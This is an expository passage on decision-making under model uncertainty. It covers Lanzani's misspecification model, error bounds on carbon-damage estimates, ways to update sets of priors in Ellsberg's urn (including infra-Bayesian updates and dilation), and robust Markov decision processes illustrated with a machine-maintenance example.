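The evidence on real taxpayers comes from Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020). Lanzani reports that around 40% of people held beliefs that matched a straight-line simplification of the tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. He attributes this to the remainder noticing that their simple model was failing and relying on it less. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky also point out that everybody might hold the simplified belief and respond to it only weakly. Lanzani's theory could explain this too, but so could ordinary inertia. The percentages are consistent with the theory but are a weak test of it, because they don't measure how badly each person's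 model fitted or how much she doubted it.

Doubt can also push behaviour in the wrong direction. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer doesn't realise that sellers with higher asking prices have better goods, so she bids too low. Her model fits the data badly, which makes her more cautious. Because the safe course is to bid nothing, caution can drive her out of the market when she should be bidding more.

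### Policies that go in cycles

When c lies between 0.83 and 2.9, the worker never settles on one income. At the low income she sees low tax rates that lead her to earn more, and at the high income she sees high rates that lead her to cut back.

Lanzani finds a different kind of cycle in monetary policy. A central bank doesn't know that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy its model fits well, so its doubts fade and it tries the aggressive one. The model then fits badly, the doubts return, and the bank goes back to the conservative policy. If c is small enough, neither policy is stable, though the share of time the bank spends on each can be stable in the long run. Lanzani considers this consistent with the policy cycles that Sargent and others have documented, though Lanzani's model has only two policies and is not estimated from data.

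Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, describe a similar central bank that switches between a fixed exchange rate and a managed one. They add a penalty on the Shannon entropy of the worst-case distribution, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. The adversary then prefers worst cases that concentrate on a few outcomes. With one safe and one risky action, a large enough penalty ends the cycle, and behaviour settles on one action.

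Oddly, the adversary incurs the charge even when he can do no harm, and this raises the option's value. With parameters from the paper's examples, a guaranteed payoff of 0.4 has a value of 0.68 merely because two irrelevant outcomes are equally likely.

### Does a bound on error make sense?

Another way to allow for wrong models is to put a limit on how wrong they can be. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, object that such a limit can have a perverse effect. Suppose a government wants to know the damage β done by a tonne of carbon, and two methods put it at $90 and $110. Each method has unlimited data, so the gap comes entirely from errors in the methods. The government assumes that the two squared errors add up to at most 900. For any value of β, they add up to

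(90 − β)² + (110 − β)² = 200 + 2(β − 100)².

The first term on the right, usually written J, is the part of the error that can be detected from the data. The second term depends on how far the true value lies from the pseudo-true value of 100, and it cannot be detected from any data. Since J takes up part of the allowance of 900, a larger J leaves less room for the second term.

| Estimates | J | Values of β within the limit | 50% interval of Andrews and colleagues |
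|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 110 | 200 | 81.3 to 118.7 | 90 to 110 |
| 80 and 120 | 800 | 92.9 to 107.1 | 80 to 120 |
| 70 and 130 | 1,800 | None | 70 to 130 |

So the more the methods disagree, the more precise the answer becomes, until no value is left. This follows from the assumption, because if the total error cannot exceed the limit, a large visible error leaves little room for a hidden one. The mistake is to keep the limit at 900 after seeing the methods disagree by $40, when most people would take the disagreement as a reason to raise the limit.

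The intervals that Andrews and colleagues propose widen with J and require no limit on the error. They rely on the assumption that errors of a given size are equally likely in every direction, so an error that moves both estimates in the same direction is as likely as one that moves them in opposite directions. This is a strong assumption for climate damages. If both methods omit the same kind of harm, they might give $99 and $101, and the 95% interval would run from about $87 to $113 even if the true figure were $200. The stated coverage is also an average over the cases that the decision-maker thought possible before seeing the data, so it may not hold for the data she has.

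The objection doesn't apply directly to the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, which has no fixed allowance that the data could use up. Under this criterion, the government becomes more cautious when its models disagree more. For example, moving the two probabilities from 0.08 and 0.12 to 0.06 and 0.14 raises the value of going without the tax from 17.6 to 20.3. But if θ is fixed, the criterion doesn't respond when the models agree with each other and fit the data badly. Lanzani's rule does respond to a bad fit, because a larger misfit lowers θ.

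Andrews and colleagues also show that there is little support for simply using the pseudo-true value. Someone who admits that her model may be wrong can end up certain of that value only if she believed beforehand that the error was almost surely tiny. If she gave even a very small weight to larger errors of every kind, any positive J would leave her uncertain. Publishing J alongside an estimate at least lets a policymaker see when this is the case. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) recommend that researchers report J more widely, because in large samples it measures how far an estimate could move under other methods with a given standard error.

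## Learning one colour in the urn: how to update a set of distributions

Lanzani's policymaker responds to data by adjusting a penalty that reflects how much she doubts her models. Someone who uses the plain worst-case rule has no such penalty, so new evidence has to change her set of distributions. Bayes' rule gives the update for a single distribution. But if she applies it to every distribution in the set, one piece of news can make her abandon the plan she made beforehand, as Ellsberg's urn shows.

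### A plan that reverses itself

The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, and the probability b of drawing black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. This time a dealer draws a ball and looks at it. If it is yellow, the player wins $100. Otherwise, the dealer tells her it isn't yellow, and she chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black.

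Planning to choose black gives her the black-or-yellow ticket, whose worst case is still 2/3, and planning to choose red gives her the red-or-yellow ticket, whose worst case is still 1/3. So she plans to choose black.

Now the dealer says "not yellow". The obvious response is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, which is called prior-by-prior conditioning, full Bayesian updating or the generalised Bayes rule. The probability of red becomes

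(1/3) / (1/3 + b),

which ranges from 1/3 (no yellow balls) to 1 (no black balls). The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, by 1/3 to 0, so she chooses red and reverses her plan.

The reversal can be expensive. If her utility is linear in money and she already holds the black ticket, she will pay $30 to swap it for the red one, because the red ticket's worst-case average of $33.33, less $30, is still better than the black ticket's worst case of nothing. Before the draw, her plan guaranteed an average of $66.67. If there are no yellow balls, swapping leaves her with an average of $3.33.

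Dynamic consistency requires that a plan which is best at the outset remain best when it is time to carry it out. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that the reversal doesn't depend on an extreme set of distributions. In the colours used here, their example restricts b to values between 1/4 and 5/12. After "not yellow", the probability of red lies between 4/9 and 4/7, and that of black between 3/7 and 5/9. Red's worst case, 4/9, is still better than black's, 3/7.

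This happens because a bet on black or yellow is hedged: an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones. Once the dealer rules out yellow, conditioning removes the yellow winnings, so they no longer make up for a shortage of black balls.

### Carrying the value of the other branch

In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a way to avoid the reversal. After the news, the player ranks her options by using her original set to compare complete plans, including what each would have paid on yellow. Infra-Bayesianism turns this into an update. For each distribution in the set, the player keeps a measure and an offset. The measure is the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, not rescaled to add up to 1. The offset is what she expected to earn from the outcomes the news ruled out. To value an option, she adds its expectation under each measure to the matching offset and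 takes the smallest total.

Here are three of the pairs, with winning $100 counted as 1.

| b | Measure of red | Measure of black | Offset from yellow | Total for red | Total for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, exactly as before the draw, and she keeps to her plan.

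Both parts of the pair are necessary. The unscaled measures record how well each distribution predicted "not yellow", which had probability 1 if b = 2/3 but only 1/3 if b = 0. Without the offsets, however, black would be worth b, which is 0 in the worst case, and she would switch to red. A distribution that gave "not yellow" a low probability has little measure left, so without its offset it looks like the worst case even if its expected payoff from the outcomes now ruled out was high.

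*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a further step that rescales the result. In the usual convention, the player subtracts the value of winning nothing on the remaining outcomes, then divides by the difference between that value and the value of winning for certain. The options keep the same ranking because the player subtracts the same amount from each option's value and divides by the same positive number. In the urn the two values are 0 and 1, so the figures stay at 1/3 and 2/3. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option, so the subtraction removes it and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The update is also linear, so a program needs to track only the corners of the set, which for this urn are the first and last rows of the table.

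An infradistribution is a set of these pairs, scaled so that a certain win is worth 1 and a certain failure 0. A credal set is the special case in which every measure adds up to 1 and every offset is zero. Updating a credal set can produce an infradistribution that isn't a credal set. Suppose yellow would have paid $50 instead of $100. After rescaling, the pair for b = 0 has measure 1/2 on red, none on black and an offset of 1/2. The pair for b = 2/3 has measure 1/2 on red, 1 on black and no offset. A black ticket that pays $50 is then worth 1/2, and so is one that pays $100. No credal set could give both values, because doubling a ticket's payoffs doubles its expectation under every distribution.

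### The price of keeping the plan

Suppose two people watch the same draw. The dealer has promised the first person $100 if the ball is yellow, and the second person nothing. Both hear "not yellow" and may now choose the red ticket or the black one. The first person takes black and the second takes red. They have the same information about the urn and the same prospects, and differ only in a promise that has lapsed. Someone promised $50 would be indifferent between the tickets.

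The measure-and-offset update therefore violates consequentialism, which in this literature means that a choice should depend only on outcomes that can still happen. It also mixes belief with desire. A Bayesian can revise her probabilities without knowing the payoffs, but an offset is an amount of utility, so calculating it requires knowing the player's payoffs and her plans for the other branches. The player also has to remember those plans, or at least their value.

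Hanany and Klibanoff defend this dependence by following an argument Mark Machina made in 1989. If a person's preferences treat black and yellow as complements before the draw, an update that leaves out what yellow would have paid discards something she cared about. The argument is most convincing for an agent designed in advance to meet a guarantee. The guarantees for the agent with an infinite future concerned its whole policy, valued at the first step, and an agent that departs from the policy midway can lose them. The argument is less convincing for a person who now faces a choice between red and black and wonders why a payment she can no longer receive should matter.

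### Other remedies

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the news the highest probability, and conditions them on that news. "Not yellow" is most likely if the urn has no yellow balls, so the player acts as if b = 2/3 and chooses black, as she had planned to in this game. But if yellow pays nothing, she plans before the draw to choose red, and the same update makes her switch to black.

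*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) treats this rule and prior-by-prior conditioning as the two extremes of a more general rule, which conditions only the distributions that gave the news a high enough probability. For example, the player might drop every distribution that gave "not yellow" less than half the highest available probability, which excludes any b below 1/6. Red and black then tie at a worst case of 1/3. A stricter cutoff leads her to black and a looser one to red, regardless of what yellow would have paid. Hanany and Klibanoff's results show that such reversals can be avoided if the procedure takes account of the choice she faces, but the 2021 paper treats them as an unavoidable consequence of a procedure that works for any set and any event.

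*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* lists two more classical rules, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. In this urn, Dempster's rule agrees with maximum likelihood. The geometric rule divides the lowest probability of each remaining colour by the lowest probability of "not yellow", which gives 1 for red and 0 for black. The measure-and-offset update gives these same values, after rescaling, when yellow pays nothing, and it gives those of Dempster's rule when yellow pays $100. Each rule therefore amounts to a fixed assumption about what the ticket would have paid on yellow. Prior-by-prior conditioning, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives from axioms, amounts to assuming that yellow would have paid exactly what the ticket is now worth.

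*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that Dempster's rule and the geometric rule can disagree about whether the same news makes a probability more or less precise. It also shows that prior-by-prior conditioning and the geometric rule can leave complete ignorance unchanged, however strong the data. Prior-by-prior conditioning can do this because the set of all possible priors includes, for each composition of the urn, a prior that gives it probability 1, and that probability stays at 1 until the data rule the composition out.

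Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed changing the original set instead of the update. In a rectangular set, the probability of the news and the probabilities after it vary independently, which also makes long plans easier to compute. Here the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of red after that news also ranges from 1/3 to 1. Combining them freely allows a probability of red as low as 1/9 or as high as 1, although the player knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The worst case for the black-or-yellow ticket falls from 2/3 to 0. The player therefore plans to choose red from the start and never reverses, but she no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. Rectangular sets suit problems in which each stage has separate uncertainty.

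She could also commit to her plan by choosing the ticket before the dealer looks or by resolving to follow through. If she can't commit but foresees that she will switch to red (reasoning called backward induction), she can expect only the 1/3 guarantee, so she should be willing to pay up to $33.33 to choose before hearing the news. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that backward induction rules out Ellsberg's pattern in games like this one, because once the dealer has said "not yellow", the remaining choice is the same whether yellow would have paid $100 or nothing.

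Under their own rules, the player conditions only some of the distributions, chosen so that her plan stays optimal. If yellow would have paid $100, she keeps only distributions with b of 1/3 or more. If it would have paid nothing, she keeps only those with b of 1/3 or less. She compares her plan only with alternatives that pay the same on yellow, because a different plan might pay more on the remaining colours by paying less on yellow.

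Hanany and Klibanoff show that she cannot keep just b = 1/3 in both games and be indifferent between red and black. They add an option to the version with b between 1/4 and 5/12. The new option pays 19/36 on either red or black, and the same on yellow as the other options do. It changes neither plan. But to keep choosing red when yellow pays nothing, she must now give red a probability of at least 19/36, and to keep choosing black when yellow pays the prize, she must give red at most 17/36. No single set of updated distributions satisfies both conditions.

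The table gives the worst-case values of betting on red and on black after learning that the ball is not yellow, for the full range of b. The two plans were to choose red if yellow paid nothing and black if yellow paid $100. For Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the table uses the largest sets of distributions that still lead to following each plan.

| Update | Yellow paid nothing: red, black | Yellow paid $100: red, black | Plan reversed |
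|---|---|---|---|
| Condition every distribution | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | Second |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | First |
| Geometric rule | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Second |
| Measure and offset, unscaled | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | Neither |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/2 | Neither |
| Rectangular set | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | Neither, but the second plan is now red |

### Dilation

News can also make a precise probability vague. Let H be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be an independent event whose probability p is completely unknown. A friend who has seen both says whether they agree, meaning that both happened or neither did. Call this event E. Its probability is

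p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2,

whatever p is. The probability that H and E both hold is p/2, so the probability of H given E is p. By the same calculation, it is 1 − p if E is false. Before the friend speaks, H has probability 1/2 under every distribution in the set. Afterwards its probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever answer he gives.

This is dilation. It happens here because E is evidence for H if U is likely and evidence against H if U is unlikely, and the set contains both kinds of distribution. If p were known to be 1/2, learning E would not change the probability of H.

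Suppose that a bet on heads costs $40 and pays $100. Without the friend's answer, it is worth $10 on average. After either answer, its worst case is a loss of $40, so a person who conditions every distribution refuses it. If she foresees this, she will pay up to $10 not to hear the answer. A narrower set reduces the problem but does not remove it. If p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, she takes the bet after either answer but then values it at only $5, half of what it was worth to her before.

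Wasserman and Seidenfeld characterised the sets of distributions that are prone to dilation in a 1993 paper. Their 1994 paper, *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, points out that dilation conflicts with a result of Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision. Good argues that a person who receives information can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. The worst-case bettor can still do this, but the argument also assumes that, after hearing the answer, she will still want to carry out the plan that was best beforehand, and for her that assumption fails. She is averse to information because she foresees abandoning that plan, which is the same inconsistency as in the urn.

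Carrying offsets removes it. After hearing that E holds, she compares betting with refusing and adds to each what she would have earned from the bet if E had been false, which is 50(1 − p) − 20 dollars. Betting adds 50p − 20, for a total of $10 under every distribution. Refusing adds nothing, and its worst total is a loss of $20, at p = 1, so she bets. If the friend had offered the bet only if E turned out to be true, she would have no gain from E being false to offset the risk, and she would refuse.

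Maximum-likelihood updating does not help, because every value of p gives E the same probability, so the rule drops none of them. A rectangular set avoids the harm from information only by letting the coin's probability of heads range from 0 to 1 from the start, so she never takes the bet. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules preserve her plan to take the bet by keeping only values of p of at least 0.4 after one answer and at most 0.6 after the other. Neither answer is evidence about p, so in this case the selection only protects the plan and cannot be an inference about which distributions are true.

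### The dispute over imprecise belief

Some philosophers and economists take these problems as reasons to reject sets of distributions. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational probabilities must be sharp, meaning single numbers. He imagined two bets on the same event, offered one after the other to someone who knows both are coming. The first loses $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both gains $5 for certain. With any sharp probability, at least one of the bets is favourable. But if her probability for the event ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet taken alone could lose money on average, and a permissive rule such as Levi's or Walley's allows her to refuse first one and then the other.

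A worst-case chooser who looks ahead avoids refusing both bets. If she takes the first bet, adding the second turns a worst case of −$5 into a certain $5, so she will take that too. She foresees this and takes the first. A follower of Levi or Walley can also avoid refusing both, by judging whole plans and excluding that one. Elga replied that this makes the second choice depend implausibly on the first. Someone who refused the first bet must now accept the second, while someone who never heard of the first may refuse it, even though their prospects are identical. This is the same objection as the one about the lapsed promise, and judging whole plans doesn't answer it.

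Roger White's objection, also from 2010, concerns belief more than money. In an example with the same structure as the agreeing coin, he found it absurd that a person who knows the coin is fair should lose all confidence in the probability of 1/2 after hearing something that seems irrelevant to how it landed. Worse, she knows in advance that this will happen whatever she hears. Under a common principle called reflection, someone who knows what she will reasonably believe tomorrow should believe it today.

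James Joyce replied the same year that the friend's answer does bear on the coin, but in a direction that depends on U and that the person doesn't know. He also denied that she can foresee her later belief. The interval is 0 to 1 after either answer, but the distribution that makes U 90% likely gives heads a probability of 0.9 after one answer and 0.1 after the other, so the two states of belief differ even though they have the same range. This seems a good answer to the argument from reflection. It doesn't help the bettor, who still refuses the bet in either state because the worst-case rule depends only on the bottom of the range.

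Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, then so is behaviour that economists usually regard as mistaken, such as letting sunk costs affect a choice or paying to avoid information. They also doubted that a set of distributions counts as a belief if nobody can say how to update it. They thought people learn to be wary of unknown odds from situations where somebody can rig them, and then misapply that lesson in the laboratory. The results from Oechssler and Roomets's marble machine, which nobody could rig, weaken this explanation, though people could still be wary there out of habit.

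Marciano Siniscalchi replied that a person whose ranking changes can predict what she will do later and choose the best plan she will actually follow. Paying to avoid information then helps her commit to that plan, like leaving a credit card at home. This explains the behaviour, but an outsider would still say that she is paying to avoid a problem her own update created. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele accepted in 2016 that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs. They preferred decision rules that permit a person to avoid free evidence over rules that require her to avoid it. Prior-by-prior conditioning combined with the worst-case rule does require this in the case of the $40 bet, so their reply defends imprecise belief but counts against the worst-case rule.

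Defenders of sharp probabilities keep Bayes' rule, stable plans and the value of free information, but they must call Ellsberg's choices a mistake and name a number for U without evidence for one. White was willing to use symmetry to choose the number, but symmetry gives different numbers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Defenders of sets can refuse to name a number. But if they also keep Ellsberg's choices in both versions of the dealer's game, they must either let lapsed promises influence later choices or accept that a person will sometimes abandon her plan or pay to avoid hearing the news.

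## Maintaining a machine: robust planning over many steps

In the urn, a rectangular set kept the player's plans consistent but made her act as if she didn't know that exactly 30 balls were red. Planning over many steps involves a similar trade-off, because rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute but can allow combinations of bad luck that nobody considers plausible.

A factory owner has a machine that is either working or broken. If she runs it hard for one step, it earns 10 and breaks with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If she runs it gently, it earns 6 and breaks with probability 0.05. Repairing a broken machine costs 20 and takes one step. Her discount factor γ is 0.9.

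With a single breakdown probability, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a distribution over the next state that depends only on s and a. In a robust MDP, each state and action has a set 𝒫(s, a) of next-state distributions instead of just one.

Let W be the value of a working machine and B the value of a broken one. If the owner always runs the machine hard and it breaks with probability p, then

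W = 10 + 0.9[(1 − p)W + pB] and B = −20 + 0.9W.

Solving these gives W = (10 − 18p)/(0.1 + 0.09p), which is 75.2 at p = 0.1 and 36.2 at p = 0.3. The same calculation for always running gently gives 48.8. The worst-case rule therefore favors running gently, though running hard is better when p is below about 0.23.

### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing plans one at a time soon becomes impossible, as it did for the agent with an infinite future. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that a single equation can replace the comparison:

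V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[V(next state)] }.

This is the robust Bellman equation, which is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum added. We can solve the robust equation by value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. Starting from zero, value iteration gives the following values for the machine.

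| Sweep | Run hard, worst case | Run gently | Value if working | Value if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | −20 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 | −11 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 17.2 | −7.7 |
| Limit | 47.2 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 23.9 |

The first sweep favours running hard because it ignores the future. Every later sweep favours running gently.

Value iteration converges because each sweep brings any two guesses closer by a factor of γ. Suppose two guesses V and U differ by at most c at every state. Their expectations under any one distribution then also differ by at most c. The distribution that is worst for U gives V an expectation at most c higher, so V's minimum is at most c above U's, and the same holds with V and U swapped. Adding the reward leaves the difference unchanged, discounting shrinks it to at most γc, and taking the best action cannot enlarge it. The right-hand side is therefore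 a contraction. A sweep leaves any solution unchanged, so it could not bring two different solutions closer, which means there is at most one. Successive sweeps change the values by amounts that shrink geometrically, so the values converge to that solution.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a bound on the number of sweeps. For this machine, 100 sweeps are enough to bring every value within 0.01 of the limit.

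### Where the proof needs rectangularity

The convergence proof works for any compact set of models. We need rectangularity only to show that the solution V is the most any plan can guarantee.

Half of that claim holds without it. Suppose the owner takes the maximising action in every state. Whichever distribution in 𝒫(s, a) applies, her reward now plus the discounted V of the next state averages at least V(s). The same is true at the next state, and so on, so the plan earns at least V. Because this argument doesn't require the same distribution to apply at every step, the guarantee also covers a machine whose breakdown probability drifts between 0.1 and 0.3.

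We also need to show that no plan guarantees more than V. For each state and action, we can choose the distribution that minimises the expected value of V. If the set is rectangular, combining these choices gives a model in the set. Under that model, V solves the ordinary Bellman equation, so no plan earns more than V.

If the set isn't rectangular, the combined model may lie outside it, and V may be too low. Suppose each step is hot or cold with equal probability, and the owner sees which before she chooses. The machine contains oil of unknown thickness. When run hard, it breaks with probability 0.1 + 0.2x in the heat and 0.3 − 0.2x in the cold, where x depends on the oil and is the same unknown number between 0 and 1 in both. A rectangular set allows 0.3 in both kinds of weather, even though no single x gives that, so the robust plan is to run the machine gently, which is worth 48.8. If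 the owner always runs the machine hard, its average breakdown probability is 0.2 whatever x is, and the plan is worth 54.2 before she knows the first step's weather.

### Links between actions in the same state

The sets so far have let the worst distribution vary separately with each state and action, a property called sa-rectangularity. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem (2013) studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, which still treats states separately but allows the distributions for different actions in the same state to be linked.

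For example, suppose the weather no longer matters but the owner has two cutting tools for running hard. One breaks the machine with probability 0.1 + 0.2x and the other with probability 0.3 − 0.2x. Using either tool all the time has a worst-case value of 36.2. Flipping a fair coin at each step to choose between them makes the breakdown probability 0.2 and the value 54.2 for every x. This is the same hedge as mixing the black and yellow tickets in Ellsberg's urn.

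A robust MDP is equivalent to a game between the owner and an adversary, and the two kinds of set correspond to different orders of play. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can in effect respond to the action she takes, so the owner gains nothing by randomizing, and some best plan is deterministic. With an s-rectangular set, the two choose at the same time. The maximum in the Bellman equation then ranges over lotteries on actions, and the minimum over the linked distributions for all the actions in a state, but the contraction proof still works.

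Grand-Clément shows that there is always a best lottery that uses at most one more action than the dimension of the set of distributions at that state. The tools' probabilities lie on a line, so two actions are enough. The best lottery's probabilities can be irrational, though. In one of his examples, with two states and a discount factor of 1/2, the best lottery gives one action probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

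An s-rectangular set must also be convex for a fixed lottery over actions in each state to be best. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a choice between two actions, where one leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward. Both states lead back to the start. If one action is always right but the agent doesn't know which, tossing a coin every time is worth 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9, while a plan that tries one action and learns from the result is worth 4.29. But if the set also contains every intermediate probability, both actions may lead to the rewarding state half the time. Then there is nothing to learn, and no plan guarantees more than 2.37.

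This is consistent with the earlier result that adding mixtures never changes a worst-case expectation, because that result concerned lotteries between whole environments, where the draw happens once and the agent can find out the outcome. Mixing transition probabilities instead amounts to a fresh draw at every step.

### Links between states

When the set links the probabilities in different states, even finding the worst case for one fixed plan can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that turns an old puzzle about routes into a problem of this kind.

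Suppose n towns are connected by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home, in one of the towns, and earns 1 whenever she is there. She makes no choices. An adversary chooses the probability of each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads out. These conditions link his choices across towns and limit the average time between her visits home to at most n steps. He wants to make her discounted total as small as possible. Because of discounting, an early return adds more to her total than an equally late one takes away, so he does best if every trip takes exactly n steps, which gives her a total of 1/(1 − γⁿ), where γ is the discount factor. This is possible only if some route from home visits every other town once and then returns.

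A fast general method for computing worst cases would therefore determine whether such a route exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard and has no known fast algorithm. The adversary's set is compact and convex, so those properties aren't enough to make worst cases easy to compute. Without the condition on incoming roads, the set would be rectangular and value iteration would solve the problem easily.

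Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle than uncertain breakdown probabilities. If the owner knew every breakdown probability but not the price of her output, the value of a plan would be linear in the unknown prices. She could assume any relationship between prices in different states, and with finitely many price scenarios she could find the best plan by linear programming. Breakdown probabilities also affect how often the machine reaches each state, so the value is not linear in them.

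### The cost of each sweep

With S states and A actions, an ordinary sweep averages over S next states for each of the SA state-action pairs. This takes about S²A multiplications, or 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions. A robust sweep must also find the worst distribution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and each distribution has 1,000 entries.

The dual formulas from the device example make this practical. For a relative-entropy ball of radius r, with −V as the loss, we only need to search for the best θ. Each trial value of θ takes one pass over the next states. The bound is convex in θ, so about 30 rounds of halving the search interval give a very accurate answer. A robust sweep takes roughly 30 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or 300 million visits to single entries in this case. Total variation adds even less computation, because we can sort the states by value once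 per sweep, then for each pair move probability r from the best next states to the worst.

The calculation for the device also applies to the machine. If the reference breakdown probability is 0.1 and the radius is 0.05, the worst-case breakdown probability is again 0.207, and always running hard is worth about 53. If the radius exceeds 0.07, the robust plan is to run the machine gently instead.

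With an s-rectangular set, the planner must solve a max-min problem at each state instead of a separate minimisation for each action. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that evaluating the right-hand side can take too much computation in practice, even though few sweeps are needed. Fast methods exist for several common distances.

### Disaster at every step

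Rectangular sets are often too pessimistic, because their worst case puts every breakdown probability at the top of its interval at every step. If the owner estimates 20 of these probabilities from separate data, and each has a 1 in 40 chance of being above the top of its interval, the chance that all 20 are above the top of their intervals is about 1 in 10³².

Shrinking the intervals would help, but the owner would lose protection against a single bad estimate. Changing the shape of the set is a more direct remedy, but Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. He also proves that only s-rectangular sets always allow one plan to be best from every starting distribution. Using a less pessimistic set that isn't s-rectangular therefore requires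 a larger state space, restrictions on the rewards, or a different method of solution.

Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu took the first of these courses in 2012. Their principle, "lightning does not strike twice", allows only a bounded number of departures from the estimated probabilities. Suppose the machine normally breaks with probability 0.1 when run hard, but the adversary can raise this to 0.3 on up to k steps. Because of discounting, he does most harm by doing so as early as possible. The value of always running hard falls as k grows, from 75.2 when k is 0 to 49.4 when k is 8 and 47.7 when k is 9. The owner should therefore run the machine hard if she expects at most eight bad steps. To solve such problems in general, the state has to record how many departures the adversary has left, which makes the problem rectangular again but multiplies the number of states.

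Factored sets require a restriction on the rewards instead. Each next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. For example, running hard might expose the machine to heavy wear 80% of the time and light wear 20%, while running gently does the reverse. The adversary chooses the next-state distributions for heavy and light wear, and the same choice applies to every state and action. If rewards don't depend on the next state, each factor's worst distribution is the same for all states and actions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the Bellman equation still holds for these sets.

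But this also means a factored set has the same worst case as the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it, so linking the states doesn't itself reduce the pessimism. Any improvement has to come from pooling data to estimate a few factors more precisely. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards do depend on the next state, the problem is NP-hard even with a single factor.

A coupled set can instead limit the total error across all states, so the error cannot be at its largest in every state at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies such sets, with the error measured by an Lp norm, and notes that they have no contractive Bellman operator. We can divide a total limit among the states in infinitely many ways. Each division gives a rectangular set, but we still have to find the worst division.

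The right set depends on why the probabilities are uncertain. If the machine has one fixed breakdown probability for each state, estimated from limited data, a budget or a coupled set describes the owner's uncertainty better. If the probabilities can change at any time for reasons she doesn't understand, the rectangular set is less far-fetched, and its guarantee covers those changes.

### Learning from a simulator

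The owner may have a simulator instead of a list of probabilities. For any state and action, it can produce a next state from the reference model at the centre of the set, as often as she likes. She wants a plan whose worst-case value is within ε of the best. As Appel and Kosoy point out, this setting assumes an accurate simulator and leaves out agents that must learn directly from the real environment.

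With rewards between 0 and 1, an ordinary MDP requires about SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The robust problem may require more, depending on how we measure distance. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) collected bounds in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. The table applies them to a problem with γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1, and a smallest positive transition probability of 0.01 in the reference model.

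| Set | Samples relative to an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 times |
| Chi-squared | Between 11 and 33 times |
| Relative entropy | Between 11 and 64 times |

The same radius allows different errors under each distance, so the sets in different rows are not equal in size. The figures are also rough because they omit constants. Still, the gap between total variation and the other two distances is large.

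*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that, with total variation, the robust problem is at least as easy to learn as the ordinary one. A short calculation suggests why. From any state, the adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability at least δ, the radius. The values of any two states then differ by at most 1/[1 − γ(1 − δ)], which is about 9 here, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP. When values are closer together, estimating their average takes fewer samples.

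With relative entropy, the adversary can multiply a rare event's probability several times, as in the device example, so a small error in estimating that probability can become a large error in the worst case. The older upper bound for this set was 10,000 times the ordinary requirement in the example. The 2026 result removes most of this apparent difficulty, though its lower bound shows that some of it is unavoidable.

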